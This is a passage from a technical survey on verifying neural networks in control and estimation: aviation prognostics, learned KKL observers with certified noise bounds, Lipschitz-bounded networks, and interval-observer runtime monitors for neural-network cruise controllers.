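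Cofer's employer, the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on a project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance). Formal methods are used to prove properties of software mathematically. The project's report, published in April 2023, applies them to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment, for use in ground maintenance. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the work produced concrete evidence that formal methods and supporting statistical techniques can help verify that a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended.

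A stability requirement usually has the form

if every reading changes by at most δ, the output changes by at most ε.

This limits only the effect of noise, not the whole error in the estimated bearing life.

Ideally, the requirement would hold for every sequence the estimator might receive, but long sequences have far too many entries for a grid like Zakrzewski's. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) verified stability and monotonicity in a small region around each point of a test data set. They combined abstract interpretation, which carries whole sets of inputs through the network as star methods do, with simulations that search for violations. The proofs cover only these regions, and Kirov and colleagues leave for future work the question of how well the local results represent the global requirement.

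Collins Aerospace also turned the estimator into a public test problem, which Kirov and Rollini (2024) describe in *Benchmark*. It appeared in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) and again in the 2026 contest. The problem includes three convolutional networks of different sizes. The noise-sensitivity tests change between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40%. Other tests check monotonicity, or check that the estimated life stays within a given range when the inputs stay within theirs.

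In 2026, Ladner and colleagues found that seven verifiers settled all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding violations in 17. α,β-CROWN took about a second per proof, and NNV took 8 to 13 seconds. Current verifiers can therefore handle this estimator easily when few inputs are uncertain. Noise in every reading of a long sequence is a much larger problem, which Pal and colleagues found too slow to verify for the engine.

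EASA says ForMuLA's main challenge was the scalability and applicability of the tools, and calls for more research on networks with many inputs. ForMuLA was also meant to contribute to MLEAP, a two-year research project on approving machine learning in aviation. EASA has since published MLEAP's final report.

A network that was not trained for stability can be unstable at many inputs. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, reports on an Airbus research prototype that predicts stress at 81 points of an aircraft from 216 load values. With permitted input changes of 5%, the prototype was unstable at about 45% of 1,000 test points. A gradient-guided search for violations found all of these cases, so linear relaxation and mixed-integer programming were needed only to prove stability at the remaining points. Running the quick search first greatly reduced the total computing time.

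### What aviation guidance asks for

According to EASA, the first issue of its concept paper on artificial intelligence introduced objectives for the stability of both the learning algorithm and the trained model, and the proposed second issue refined them. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes to the training data do not greatly change the resulting network. Stability of the trained model concerns changes to its inputs, including those caused by sensor noise.

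The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing a more detailed industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. In the 2023 draft that Cofer outlines, developers must show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. The evidence covers stability, robustness and generalization, which is the network's performance on new inputs between the training examples. Developers must then show that the software installed on the aircraft preserves these properties.

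For the most critical functions, Cofer proposes starting with small networks with a few numerical inputs whose ranges are known. Developers could justify such a network with formal methods, conventional mathematics or extremely dense testing. Cofer lists fuel measurement as a possible application of machine learning in aviation. EUROCAE names Radoslaw Zakrzewski, who devised the grid method for the fuel gauge, as secretary of the working group.

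The group opened a draft of ED-324 for public comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still lists ED-324 as under development. In a 2026 conference talk, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov also describes it as unfinished and expects formal methods to play a large part in approving machine learning on aircraft.

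## Observers with a learned inverse: noise bounds in a system that runs over time

The battery and engine networks received only the last 30 readings. An observer, by contrast, is a dynamical system whose internal state changes with each new reading, so every past reading, along with its sensor error, has some influence on the current estimate. The effect of the noise stays limited only if the influence of old errors fades quickly enough.

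In the Kazantzis–Kravaris/Luenberger (KKL) observer, a linear system takes in the readings, and a neural network does the nonlinear part of the work. David Luenberger introduced observers for linear systems in 1964, and Nikolaos Kazantzis and Costas Kravaris extended the idea to nonlinear ones in 1998. Suppose the hidden state changes at the rate dx/dt = g(x) and the readings are z = ψ(x) + ζ, as before. The observer's own state, ξ, follows

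dξ/dt = Aξ + Bz.

Engineers choose the matrices A and B, with A chosen so that ξ decays to zero when the readings are zero. Each entry of ξ then combines all past readings, with weights that shrink exponentially with the age of the reading. A network f maps ξ back to an estimate of the physical state, x̂ = f(ξ).

Without noise, ξ converges to a fixed function T of the current state if

T′(x) g(x) = A T(x) + Bψ(x)

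for every x, where T′ is the table of T's slopes. The left side is the rate at which T(x) changes as the physical system moves, and the right side is the rate that the observer's equation prescribes. A perfect f would be the inverse of T. Niazi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *KKL Observer Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems via Physics-Informed Learning*, restate the theorem that such an inverse exists. If any two states differ in the readings that led up to them, almost any stable A and suitable B will do, provided that ξ has m(2n + 1) entries for n state variables and m sensors. Two state variables and one sensor therefore call for five entries. The theorem gives no practical way to compute T or its inverse, so researchers train networks to approximate both.

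Recurrent networks also carry an internal state from one reading to the next. But *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) points out that designs such as LSTM and GRU mix the entries of that state nonlinearly, which makes guarantees of this kind harder to prove.

### Estimating speed from position

A KKL observer for a very simple system needs no network, and one can follow the noise through it by hand. Let an object move along a line at a constant, unknown speed v. A sensor measures its position p with an error of at most 0.1 metres. The observer has two entries:

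dξ₁/dt = −ξ₁ + z,
dξ₂/dt = −2ξ₂ + z.

With perfect readings, and once the starting values have died away, ξ₁ = p − v and ξ₂ = p/2 − v/4. Solving for the speed gives the inverse,

v = 4ξ₂ − 2ξ₁.

Noise first passes through the linear system. If every reading is off by at most 0.1, ξ₁ can be off by at most 0.1 and ξ₂ by at most 0.1/2 = 0.05, however long the observer runs. The vector ξ is therefore off by at most √(0.1² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.112. The inverse then amplifies this error by at most its Lipschitz constant, √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.47, so the error in the speed is at most 4.47 × 0.112 ≈ 0.5 metres per second.

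The true worst error is 0.1 metres per second, a fifth of the 0.5 bound. To reach 0.5, the noise would have to push ξ₁ and ξ₂ in opposite directions, each by its full amount, but the same readings drive both. A constant error of 0.1 raises ξ₁ by 0.1 and ξ₂ by 0.05, and these cancel in 4ξ₂ − 2ξ₁. The worst error occurs when the noise stays at one limit until 0.69 seconds before the present, then jumps to the other.

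A faster observer is more sensitive to noise. Doubling the decay rates from 1 and 2 to 2 and 4 makes the starting error decay twice as fast and halves the effect of the noise on ξ. But the inverse becomes v = 16ξ₂ − 8ξ₁, which is four times as steep, so the limit doubles to 1 metre per second and the true worst error to 0.2. Niazi and colleagues describe this problem in general terms. With fast decay, T maps all the physical states into a small region, so its inverse has to be steep to separate them. They recommend fast decay and a small Lipschitz constant to limit the effect of noise, but the two conflict because faster decay makes the inverse's Lipschitz constant larger.

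### The error equation

For a nonlinear system, f is only an approximate inverse, and the learned T does not satisfy its equation exactly. Both inaccuracies add to the error. Earlier bounds on that error contained quantities that nobody could compute, such as the distance between f and the unknown perfect inverse. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (Berin-Costain, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with three quantities that a verifier can bound over a stated region of states.

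Call the learned transformation T̂. The observer does not need it in operation, but the proof does. The three quantities are:

- R, the greatest length of the residual r(x) = T̂′(x)g(x) − A T̂(x) − Bψ(x), which is zero where T̂ satisfies the equation exactly;
- K, a Lipschitz constant of the inverse network f;
- E, the greatest reconstruction error ‖f(T̂(x)) − x‖, which remains even when ξ is exactly where it should be.

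Let e = ξ − T̂(x) be the error in the observer's coordinates. Subtracting the rate of change of T̂(x) from that of ξ gives

de/dt = Aξ + Bψ(x) + Bζ − T̂′(x)g(x) = Ae − r(x) + Bζ.

The term Ae shrinks the error, while the residual and the noise keep feeding it. In the paper's examples there is one sensor with noise bound b, B is a column of five ones, and A is diagonal with entries −λ₁ to −λ₅. The squared length of e then changes at the rate

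d‖e‖²/dt = −q² − 2e·r + 2e·Bζ, where q² = 2(λ₁e₁² + … + λ₅e₅²).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last two terms together are at most 2qs, with

s = R/√(2a) + b √(1/(2λ₁) + … + 1/(2λ₅)),

where a is the smallest λ. The error therefore shrinks whenever q exceeds 2s. Since q is at least √(2a)‖e‖, this happens whenever ‖e‖ exceeds 2s/√(2a), and in the long run

‖e‖ ≤ R/a + Gb, where G = √((1/λ₁ + … + 1/λ₅)/a).

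The last step goes from ξ to the physical state. The estimate f(ξ) differs from f(T̂(x)) by at most K‖e‖, and f(T̂(x)) differs from x by at most E. The final limit is

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ K(R/a + Gb) + E.

(Berin-Costain and colleagues prove a more general version, which reduces to this one for their examples.)

This limit covers the whole estimation error once the starting error has died away. In the first example below, that happens quickly, since e⁻²ᵗ falls below 0.3% after three units of time. The limit is a single fixed number, unlike the bounds of an interval observer, which change with the readings.

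### The Van der Pol oscillator

The Van der Pol oscillator is a standard test system that began as a model of an electrical circuit:

dx₁/dt = x₂,
dx₂/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂ − x₁.

Its trajectories settle into a limit cycle, a closed loop on which x₁ stays within ±2.1 and x₂ within ±2.7. The sensor measures only x₁. Berin-Costain and colleagues set the decay rates to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so a = 2 and G = 0.756.

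They trained T̂, a network with seven hidden layers of 128 neurons, on simulated trajectories from 100,000 starting points. The training penalized both the residual and errors in ξ. A second round of training focused on the states with the largest residuals, which for this system often lay near the limit cycle. They then covered the region around the limit cycle with small boxes and used the verifier α,β-CROWN to certify R = 0.0077, K = 23 and E = 0.023.

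| Source of error | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Residual of the transformation | 23 × 0.0077/2 | 0.089 |
| Reconstruction error | – | 0.023 |
| Total without noise | | 0.112 |
| Noise of at most 0.033 | 23 × 0.756 × 0.033 | 0.573 |
| Total with noise | | 0.685 |

Without noise, the guaranteed error is about 4% of the largest value that x₂ reaches. With noise, it is about 25%, and more than four fifths of that comes from sensor noise. The formula multiplies the noise bound by 23 × 0.756, or about 17.

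Berin-Costain and colleagues took their noise bound of 0.033 from the largest noise value in their simulation, not from a sensor's specification. They describe the noise as 1% of the peak reading, though 0.033 is closer to 1.6% of the peak on the limit cycle. In a real device, the bound would have to be set before the system runs.

The paper defines f's Lipschitz constant K for pairs of points on the surface T̂(x), but noise pushes ξ off that surface, here by up to 0.029. The proof therefore also requires K to hold in a band of at least that width around the surface.

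### Why the simulated errors are smaller

In the paper's plots, the simulated errors stay below the certified limits, with and without noise. The simulations cover only a few representative trajectories, so they do not establish how large the worst error is. But much of the looseness of the limits comes from steps in the proof that one can examine separately.

Part of it comes from the linear system. Since A is diagonal, one can bound each entry of ξ on its own: the noise can move entry i by at most b/λᵢ. Combining the five entries gives a smaller factor than G. The factor in the analysis by Niazi and colleagues, ‖B‖/a, is larger than both:

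| Bound on the linear system | Factor | Noise term | Total limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖B‖/a | 1.118 | 0.849 | 0.960 |
| G | 0.756 | 0.573 | 0.685 |
| One entry at a time | 0.605 | 0.459 | 0.571 |

So the same certified K, R and E give a guarantee of 0.571 with no further verification. The factor of 0.605 can't be lower, because a sensor that is always off by the full b moves ξ by exactly that much.

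Simulated noise seldom stays constant. The linear system averages over recent readings, so errors that change sign quickly largely cancel. An error that oscillates about three times per unit of time moves ξ by at most 0.106 times its amplitude, roughly a sixth of the effect of a constant error of the same size. An engineer who knows that the noise changes sign quickly could use a smaller factor, but a noise bound alone does not rule out a constant offset.

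The rest comes from the inverse. K is the fastest rate at which f changes anywhere in the region, in any direction, and the proof assumes that the error in ξ always points in that direction. In the speed example, this assumption alone made the limit five times too large.

Berin-Costain, Liu and Morris (2026), in *Residual-Corrected Physics-Informed Neural Network KKL Observers with Input-to-State Stability Guarantees*, ran two observers on a similar system, a stiffer Van der Pol oscillator, with noise made of two slow sine waves. With a noise bound of 0.001, the observers' largest errors over six trajectories were 0.0041 and 0.0042, about four times the noise bound, compared with the certificate's factor of 17. This suggests only roughly how far the certificate's bound is from measured errors, because the oscillator, observers and noise all differ from those in the certificate.

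### The reverse Duffing oscillator

Berin-Costain and colleagues' second example is the reverse Duffing oscillator, dx₁/dt = x₂³ and dx₂/dt = −x₁, again with a sensor for x₁ only. The decay rates are 1 to 5. The certified residual is much smaller than before, R = 0.000513, but K is 235.7 and E is 0.0598. The limit without noise is 235.7 × 0.000513 + 0.0598 = 0.181.

The Van der Pol oscillator is the only system for which they report a limit that includes noise. For the reverse Duffing oscillator, the same formula multiplies the noise bound by 356. A noise bound of 0.0005 would double the limit of 0.181, and one of 0.033 would raise it to 11.9. Always estimating zero would give a lower limit than 11.9, because every state that the system can reach from the chosen starting points lies within about 7.1 of zero.

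K is so large because the readings barely depend on x₂ near zero. When x₁ is zero and x₂ has a small value s, x₁ changes at the rate s³. The states with x₂ = 0.037 and x₂ = −0.037 are 0.074 apart, but the exact transformation T maps them to points only 0.0001 apart. A network with K = 235.7 can produce estimates for these points that differ by at most 0.025, so at least one estimate must be wrong by about 0.025 or more, even with perfect readings. As s goes to zero, the gap between the two points shrinks as s³, so no finite K makes the inverse exact.

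By the same calculation, cutting the Lipschitz constant to a quarter would double this unavoidable error to about 0.05. It would also cut the noise term to a quarter, from 11.8 to 2.9 for a noise bound of 0.033. With noise of that size, a less exact inverse would give a much better guarantee, at least in this part of the state space.

### Limiting K in training

Berin-Costain and colleagues trained f only to reduce the reconstruction error, then certified the K that resulted. One can instead cap K before training, as Wei and colleagues did for learned laws of motion. For the Van der Pol observer with noise, halving K would lower the error bound by 0.331, a net improvement as long as E rose by less than that. Without noise, it would lower the bound by only 0.044, so the best K depends on how noisy the sensor is.

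One way to impose the limit is the direct parameterization that Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester published in 2023. Their idea is to generate the weights by a formula that can only produce allowed values. For a layer with one input h and one neuron, training adjusts a number y, which can take any value, and the layer calculates

m = (1 − y²)/(1 + y²) and n = −2y/(1 + y²).

The values m and n always satisfy m² + n² = 1. The layer's output is √2·m·σ(√2·n·h + c), where c is the bias and σ is an activation with a slope between 0 and 1. The layer's slope is therefore at most 2|mn| in magnitude, which cannot exceed m² + n² = 1. For example, y = 0.5 gives m = 0.6 and n = −0.8, so the bound is 0.96.

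In larger layers, m and n are matrices. A similar formula, the Cayley transform, computes them from matrices that training can adjust freely. Each neuron also has a positive scale factor that divides its incoming weights and multiplies its outgoing ones. Stacking such layers gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Multiplying by √γ at the input and again at the output changes this limit to γ. Every setting of the adjustable numbers satisfies the limit, so ordinary training methods work without change and without the semidefinite programs that some earlier methods solve during training.

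### Different limits on the Lorenz system

Tang (2023), in *Synthesis of Data-Driven Nonlinear State Observers using Lipschitz-Bounded Neural Networks*, used this parameterization to test how the limit affects a KKL observer. The observer received noisy measurements of the second variable of the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic. Its linear part had four entries with decay rates 1, 2, 4 and 8, and its inverse was a network with two hidden layers of eight neurons. Tang trained the network on 2,000 points from a simulation, holding back a fifth for validation, and repeated the training for a range of limits and noise levels.

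With a low limit, the network could not follow the steep parts of the inverse, and its error was large even on the training data. Raising the limit reduced the error at first, but beyond some point the error began to rise, and it rose more with more noise. Good choices for the limit were about 100 for noise of strength 1, 30 for strength 5 and 10 for strength 10.

After training each network, Tang bounded its Lipschitz constant with the semidefinite program of Fazlyab and colleagues, which took about a second and a half. A high limit did not always lead to a high constant. With a limit of 1,000, the constant stayed below 300.

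In a second experiment, Tang trained the networks on noise-free data and then ran them with noisy readings, as happens when engineers train an observer on a perfect simulation and install it on a real machine. With little noise, a higher limit K gave a smaller error over a wide range. From noise strength 3 upward, the choice of K had a severe effect on the error. A designer who tests only in the noise-free simulation would see the benefit of a large K but miss the harm it does when readings are noisy.

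Tang also proved a bound on the average squared error for noise-free readings, and this bound includes the square of the network's Lipschitz constant. Tang says the bound may be conservative and that readers should treat its implication, that K amplifies noise and error on new data, as qualitative. The study uses white noise, which has no upper limit, so its noise strengths and recommended values of γ don't carry over to a sensor with bounded noise. For such a sensor, the formula K(R/a + Gb) + E is a more direct guide, since a verifier can supply every term except b.

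### Learning the observer's own dynamics

A and B also affect the noise, and engineers often choose them by rule of thumb. In *Learning a Contracting KKL-observer with Local Optimal Guarantees*, Galimberti, Peralez and colleagues (2026) learn this part of the observer too. They replace the linear system with a nonlinear one whose design guarantees contraction whatever weights training produces, meaning that two copies that receive the same readings always converge to each other.

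Their limit on the long-run effect of noise again multiplies the Lipschitz constant of the inverse by a factor for the dynamics. Training makes the observer respond to small errors as a minimum-energy estimator would, rather than minimizing this product directly. Such an estimator searches for the history of the system that explains the readings with the least total noise and disturbance. For a linear system, they show that the decay rates must then equal those of the optimal estimator's error.

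A training setting controls how much the observer relies on the sensor readings. In simulations with a disturbed system but a perfect sensor, an observer trained to rely more on the readings followed the disturbed motion closely, while one trained to rely less on them depended more on the model. When the sensor is noisy, an observer that relies less on the readings is the safer choice.

The limit assumes exact maps and an inverse with a finite Lipschitz constant. The inverse for the reverse Duffing oscillator, one of the paper's two test systems, has no such constant at the origin. Galimberti and colleagues list limits that account for errors in the learned maps as future work. Their method may make an observer less sensitive to noise, but it does not certify a bound on that sensitivity.

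### Removing the residual

Better training can reduce the residual and the reconstruction error of an ordinary learned observer but not eliminate them. Berin-Costain, Liu and Morris changed the design so that neither contributes to the error once the observer has converged. They add a correction to the observer's equation:

dξ/dt = Aξ + Bz + r(x̃),

where x̃ is a provisional estimate of the state, calculated from ξ. If ξ equals T̂(x), then x̃ equals x and the correction cancels the residual exactly. This requires an exact inverse of T̂, so they build the first entries of T̂ from steps that a formula can undo. A second network then refines the displayed estimate using all the entries of ξ. Its design keeps it exact when ξ equals T̂(x), so they can train it on noisy simulations without bringing the reconstruction error back.

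For the stiffer Van der Pol oscillator, they compared this observer with one that Niazi and colleagues had released. The table gives the largest errors over six trajectories, late in each run:

| Noise bound | Corrected observer | Observer by Niazi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000001 | 0.0019 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00041 | 0.0020 |
| 0.001 | 0.0041 | 0.0042 |

Without noise, the corrected observer's only remaining error comes from the numerical simulation. With a noise bound of 0.001, its largest error is almost the same as the older observer's. The correction removes an error of about 0.002, which matters less as the noise grows. On the Lorenz system, the older observer's errors were so large, up to 15, that the corrected one did far better at every noise level tested.

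The proof gives a limit of the same form as before, without the terms for R and E, but its decay rate can no longer be chosen freely. The correction depends on ξ and can work against the decay. On the Van der Pol oscillator, the slowest decay rate of the linear part is 1.5, but Berin-Costain, Liu and Morris found a rate of only 0.173 for the corrected observer in their checks. The limit divides the noise by this rate, so removing the residual can loosen the guarantee against noise. The checks used only random samples of states, and they say that the results are not certificates and suggest neural network verification as the next step.

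### Control inputs and whole sequences

All these observers are for systems that run without commands. Most machines receive commands, which change the hidden state but do not appear in the sensor readings. Woelk, Morris and Tang (2026), in *Neural Luenberger state observer for nonautonomous nonlinear systems*, add a term ω(ξ)u to the observer's equation, where u is the command and ω is a second learned network. Their method needs no model of the plant, but it does need recorded data that include the true states. They tested it on two simulated chemical reactors. They bound only the average error, and only with a certain probability, so the bound does not cover the worst combination of sensor errors.

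State-space networks can also serve as estimators with memory. Each layer has a linear system like the one in a KKL observer, followed by an activation, and the whole network learns from data. Yoshino and colleagues designed LipSSM, which enforces its built-in Lipschitz limit on all the layers together instead of one at a time. They set the limit to 1 and searched for weights and inputs that would make the response as steep as possible. In networks of up to eight layers, they found a steepness of at least 0.996, so the design can use almost all that the limit allows.

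They also trained the network to imitate a simple system with memory, xₜ = 0.9xₜ₋₁ + uₜ, whose output is the hyperbolic tangent of xₜ. They compared it with LipKernel, an earlier design that has the same kind of limit but uses only a fixed number of past inputs. With the limit set to 10 for both, LipSSM's normalized squared error was 0.003, and the best LipKernel network's was 0.43. LipSSM took about 12 times as long to run.

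The Lipschitz constant in this work compares whole sequences, so it gives a poor bound on the error in a single estimate. If each of 100 inputs is off by at most b, the sequence of errors has a 2-norm of up to 10b. With a constant of 10, the output errors can have a 2-norm of up to 100b, and the bound allows all of that error to fall on one time step. In the simple system, each error shrinks to 0.9 of its size at every step, so noise moves the output by at most b(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10b. The sequence bound is therefore ten times too large after 100 steps and a hundred times too large after 10,000.

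## A car-following controller: bounds updated at every time step

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at the speed its driver has chosen, or at a safe distance from the car ahead if that car is slower. In the simulations described here, a neural network turns speed and distance readings into an acceleration command. A separate program, the monitor, receives the same readings and calculates a lower and an upper bound for each state variable, such as the speed of the car ahead, at every time step.

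The monitor is an interval observer, which runs two copies of the system's equations, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper bounds, and corrects both with each new reading. The learned observers of the previous section instead give a single estimate, with one error limit that engineers certify in advance. Gouzé, Rapaport and Hadj-Sadok designed interval observers for biological systems in 2000, and Xiang (2021), in *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems*, adapted them to systems that contain a neural network.

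### One update by hand

Take a system with a single state variable, which changes from one time step to the next by

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + wₜ, with readings zₜ = xₜ + ζₜ.

The disturbance w is at most 0.05 in size and the sensor noise ζ at most 0.1. Because zₜ − xₜ − ζₜ is zero, adding L times this expression changes nothing:

xₜ₊₁ = (0.9 − L)xₜ + Lzₜ − Lζₜ + wₜ.

The designer chooses L, the observer's gain. Suppose L = 0.4, xₜ lies between 1 and 2, and the sensor reads 1.6. The new upper bound is 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 1.73, and the new lower bound is 0.5 × 1 + 0.64 − 0.04 − 0.05 = 1.05. The interval's width falls from 1 to 0.68.

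At every step, the new width is half the old one plus 0.18, so it settles at 0.36. A gain of 0.9 uses only the latest reading and gives a width of 0.28, while a gain of 0 does not use the sensor and gives a width of 1. If the sensor were ten times as noisy, a gain of 0.9 would give a width of 1.9, so it would be better not to use the sensor.

The gain L cannot exceed 0.9 in an observer of this form. With L = 1.2, the factor 0.9 − L would be −0.3, so raising a bound on xₜ would lower the bound computed from it for xₜ₊₁, and the upper and lower bounds could cross.

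The interval also bounds the next reading, which must lie within 0.1 of it, between 0.95 and 1.83. If the sensor reads 1.9, at least one assumption has failed. Either the noise or the disturbance has exceeded its limit, or the equation is wrong. Raising an alarm whenever a reading falls outside this range produces no false alarms while the assumptions hold, but it misses any fault that leaves the reading within the range.

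### Bounding the network from both sides

Xiang's systems have several state variables and change continuously:

dx/dt = Ax + f(x, u), with readings z = Cx.

Here A and C are known matrices, f is the neural network, and u stands for inputs with known limits, such as the acceleration command of the car ahead. (Xiang also allows another nonlinear term, if it has known bounds.)

To bound the network's output, Xiang splits each weight matrix W into W⁺, which keeps the positive weights, and W⁻, which keeps the negative ones, with zeros in the remaining places. Two auxiliary networks then run side by side. If h_lo and h_up are bounds on a layer's inputs, its outputs lie between

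σ(W⁺h_lo + W⁻h_up + c) and σ(W⁺h_up + W⁻h_lo + c).

The formulas hold for any activation σ that never decreases. They give the same bounds as interval arithmetic, which are often loose. The two auxiliary networks together take about twice as much computation as the original network.

### Choosing the gains

With f_lo and f_up for the outputs of the auxiliary networks, the bounds on the state follow

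dx_lo/dt = Ax_lo + f_lo + L_lo(z − Cx_lo),
dx_up/dt = Ax_up + f_up + L_up(z − Cx_up).

The gains L_lo and L_up must first keep each bound on its own side of the true state. The distance e = x − x_lo changes at the rate

de/dt = (A − L_lo C)e + (f − f_lo).

The term f − f_lo is never negative. If A − L_lo C has no negative entries off its diagonal, e can never become negative either. When one entry of e reaches zero, the other entries and f − f_lo can only increase it. The same argument applies to the upper bound.

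This condition does not stop the bounds from drifting apart. The network turns a gap between the state bounds into a gap between f_lo and f_up, which widens the state bounds further. To bound this feedback, Xiang replaces every weight in the network with its absolute value and multiplies the resulting weight matrices together. The columns of the product that correspond to the state variables form a matrix U. For activations with slopes of at most 1, the gap in the output grows by at most U times the gap in the state. The state gap then stays finite if there are positive numbers v₁, v₂, … such that weighting the entries of each column of A − LC + U by these numbers gives a negative sum. Both gains must meet this condition.

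The condition multiplies v and L, which are both unknown, so Xiang treats each product of an entry of v and an entry of L as a single unknown. All the conditions are then linear and can be solved with a linear program. Dividing each product by its entry of v gives the gains in L.

In Xiang's worked example, A has rows (−2, 1) and (3, −5), one sensor measures the second variable, and u lies between −10 and 10. The program returns a gain of (0, 12.04) for the lower bound and (1, 8.00) for the upper. Subtracting each gain from the second column of A gives rows (−2, 1) and (3, −17.04) for the lower bound, and (−2, 0) and (3, −13.00) for the upper, so the bounds keep their order. With weights v = (4, 1), the proof shows that the gap stays finite, but the limit it gives is very loose. For the first variable, the limit exceeds 100 for any choice of weights, because U treats every hyperbolic tangent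 as a straight line. Using the fact that a hyperbolic tangent stays between −1 and 1 lowers the limit to about 2.2.

### When the controller acts on readings

A controller usually receives sensor readings rather than the hidden state, so the monitor can feed the same readings to both auxiliary networks, which leaves only u uncertain. Xiang points out that the choice of gains then no longer depends on the network, whatever its size.

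Suppose a controller in the single-variable system adds the command −0.6x, so that the state shrinks to 0.3 of its size at each step instead of 0.9. A monitor that bounds the command from the state interval adds 0.6 times the old width to the new one. With L = 0.4, the interval then grows by at least 10% per step, although the real system has become more stable, because the bound doesn't account for a high state producing a low command. If the monitor calculates the command from the actual reading, the command adds no uncertainty, and the width settles at 0.36 as before. Xiang assumes exact readings, but the argument also works for noisy ones, because the controller acts on the noisy reading itself.

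### The cruise-control simulations

The six state variables in Xiang's model are the position, speed and acceleration of each of the two cars. The sensors measure the controlled car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed, all without error. The only uncertainty during the run is the lead car's acceleration command, which lies between −3 and 2 m/s². In a 100-second simulation, every variable stayed between its bounds. Xiang plots the intervals but does not list their widths.

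In this model, the readings would be the same if both cars were ten metres further along the road, so no gain can reduce the uncertainty about their absolute positions. Xiang's condition for a finite gap therefore cannot hold for the position variables, and at best their intervals stay as wide as they were at the start. Using a separate interval for each position also discards the most useful reading, the radar's direct measurement of the distance between the cars. If each position is uncertain by one metre, subtracting them gives a distance that is uncertain by two metres.

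Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, added the controlled car's own position to the readings and allowed noise of up to 0.001 in every reading. For distances, this is one millimetre, far less than the error of ordinary car radar. Their controller has ReLU layers of ten neurons each. At every step, they found the exact range of the network's output with a mixed-integer program instead of auxiliary networks, using the same ReLU encoding as the second fuel gauge study. This took an average of 0.006 seconds of each 0.1-second time step.

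The exact ranges gave much tighter intervals for the controlled car's command, speed and acceleration, and similar intervals for the other variables. Lan and colleagues calculate the command's range from predicted readings, but their monitor also receives the actual readings. Running the network on the actual readings would give the command itself and make both kinds of bounds unnecessary for estimating the state.

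### Readings that leave their interval

An earlier study, Lan (2023), in *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems*, used the same noise limit with a time step of 0.05 seconds. Its monitor receives readings of all six state variables, with the lead car's values arriving by radio. Both studies added faults to the data or the command:

| Faulty quantity | Fault | Study | Detected |
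|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car's position | constant, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5 m | Lan | all |
| Lead car's speed | constant, 0.09 m/s | Lan | no |
| Lead car's speed | constant, 0.12 or 0.2 m/s | Lan | both |
| Lead car's acceleration | constant, 1, 2 or −3 m/s² | Lan | none |
| Lead car's position | oscillating, up to 5 m | Lan and colleagues | yes |
| Lead car's speed | oscillating, up to 1 m/s | Lan and colleagues | yes |
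| Controlled car's command | oscillating, up to 0.3 m/s² | Lan and colleagues | only with exact network ranges |

The monitor missed the acceleration faults because its interval for the lead car's acceleration always ran from −3 to 2 m/s², the car's whole range. That range also explains the speed results, since within 0.05 seconds the lead car's speed can fall by 0.15 m/s or rise by 0.10 m/s. With the gains that Lan prints, the predicted interval covers exactly these changes from the last reading. If the lead car's speed is steady, an offset of 0.09 m/s stays inside the interval, but one of 0.12 m/s does not.

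With these gains, a constant offset in the speed reading also triggers its alarm only once, when the fault begins. Each later prediction starts from a faulty reading, so the later readings match the predictions. An offset that grew by 0.05 m/s per step would never trigger this alarm. The position readings might still reveal it, because the faulty speed would no longer match the car's change of position. A constant offset in position causes no such mismatch, and the wrong distance goes straight to the controller.

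Another problem is that Lan's printed gains remove the noise margin from the speed bounds. The design writes L as L⁺ − L⁻, and the noise adds a margin in proportion to L⁺ + L⁻. This is correct only if neither part is negative, but the optimization problem omits that requirement. For the speeds, Lan gives L⁺ = 0.5 and L⁻ = −0.5. Their difference is 1 but their sum is 0, so each end of the interval is too tight by 0.001. The error is too small to show in the simulations, but the bounds are no longer sound. Lan and colleagues repeat the optimization problem in 2024, still without the requirement, and do not list their gains. Calculating the margin from the absolute value of L would correct the error.

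To detect a faulty command, the monitor can run a second copy of the network on the actual readings and compare its output with the command. This is a better test than checking whether the command lies within an interval, because any difference beyond rounding indicates a fault.

The network responded too weakly to the sensor faults for Lan and colleagues to detect them from the command, even with exact ranges. They detected the faults from the measured distance instead, when it left its predicted interval.

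### Gains from quadratic constraints

*Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps Xiang's observer and auxiliary networks but chooses the gains differently. Xiang's linear program represents the whole network by U, a product of weight matrices with their entries' signs removed, which tends to grow quickly with depth. Wang and colleagues instead represent each neuron separately, with LipSDP's inequality q(p − q) ≥ 0, where p is the gap between the neuron's true input and its lower or upper bound, and q is the corresponding gap in its output. The inequality allows every slope between 0 and 1, because the observer must work for any input. As in LipSDP, this leads to a matrix inequality, which here ensures that the gap between the state bounds stays finite. The condition that keeps the bounds in order remains linear.

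The change affects how quickly old uncertainty fades, but the auxiliary networks' bounds are as loose as before. Wang and colleagues tested the design on a simulated lane-keeping system for a car travelling at 30 m/s around a bend with a radius of 400 metres. The true values stayed within their bounds throughout the ten-second simulation. This was an easy test, because the four noise-free readings determine all four state variables exactly. Wang and colleagues did not compare the intervals with those from Xiang's gains.

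### The wrapping effect

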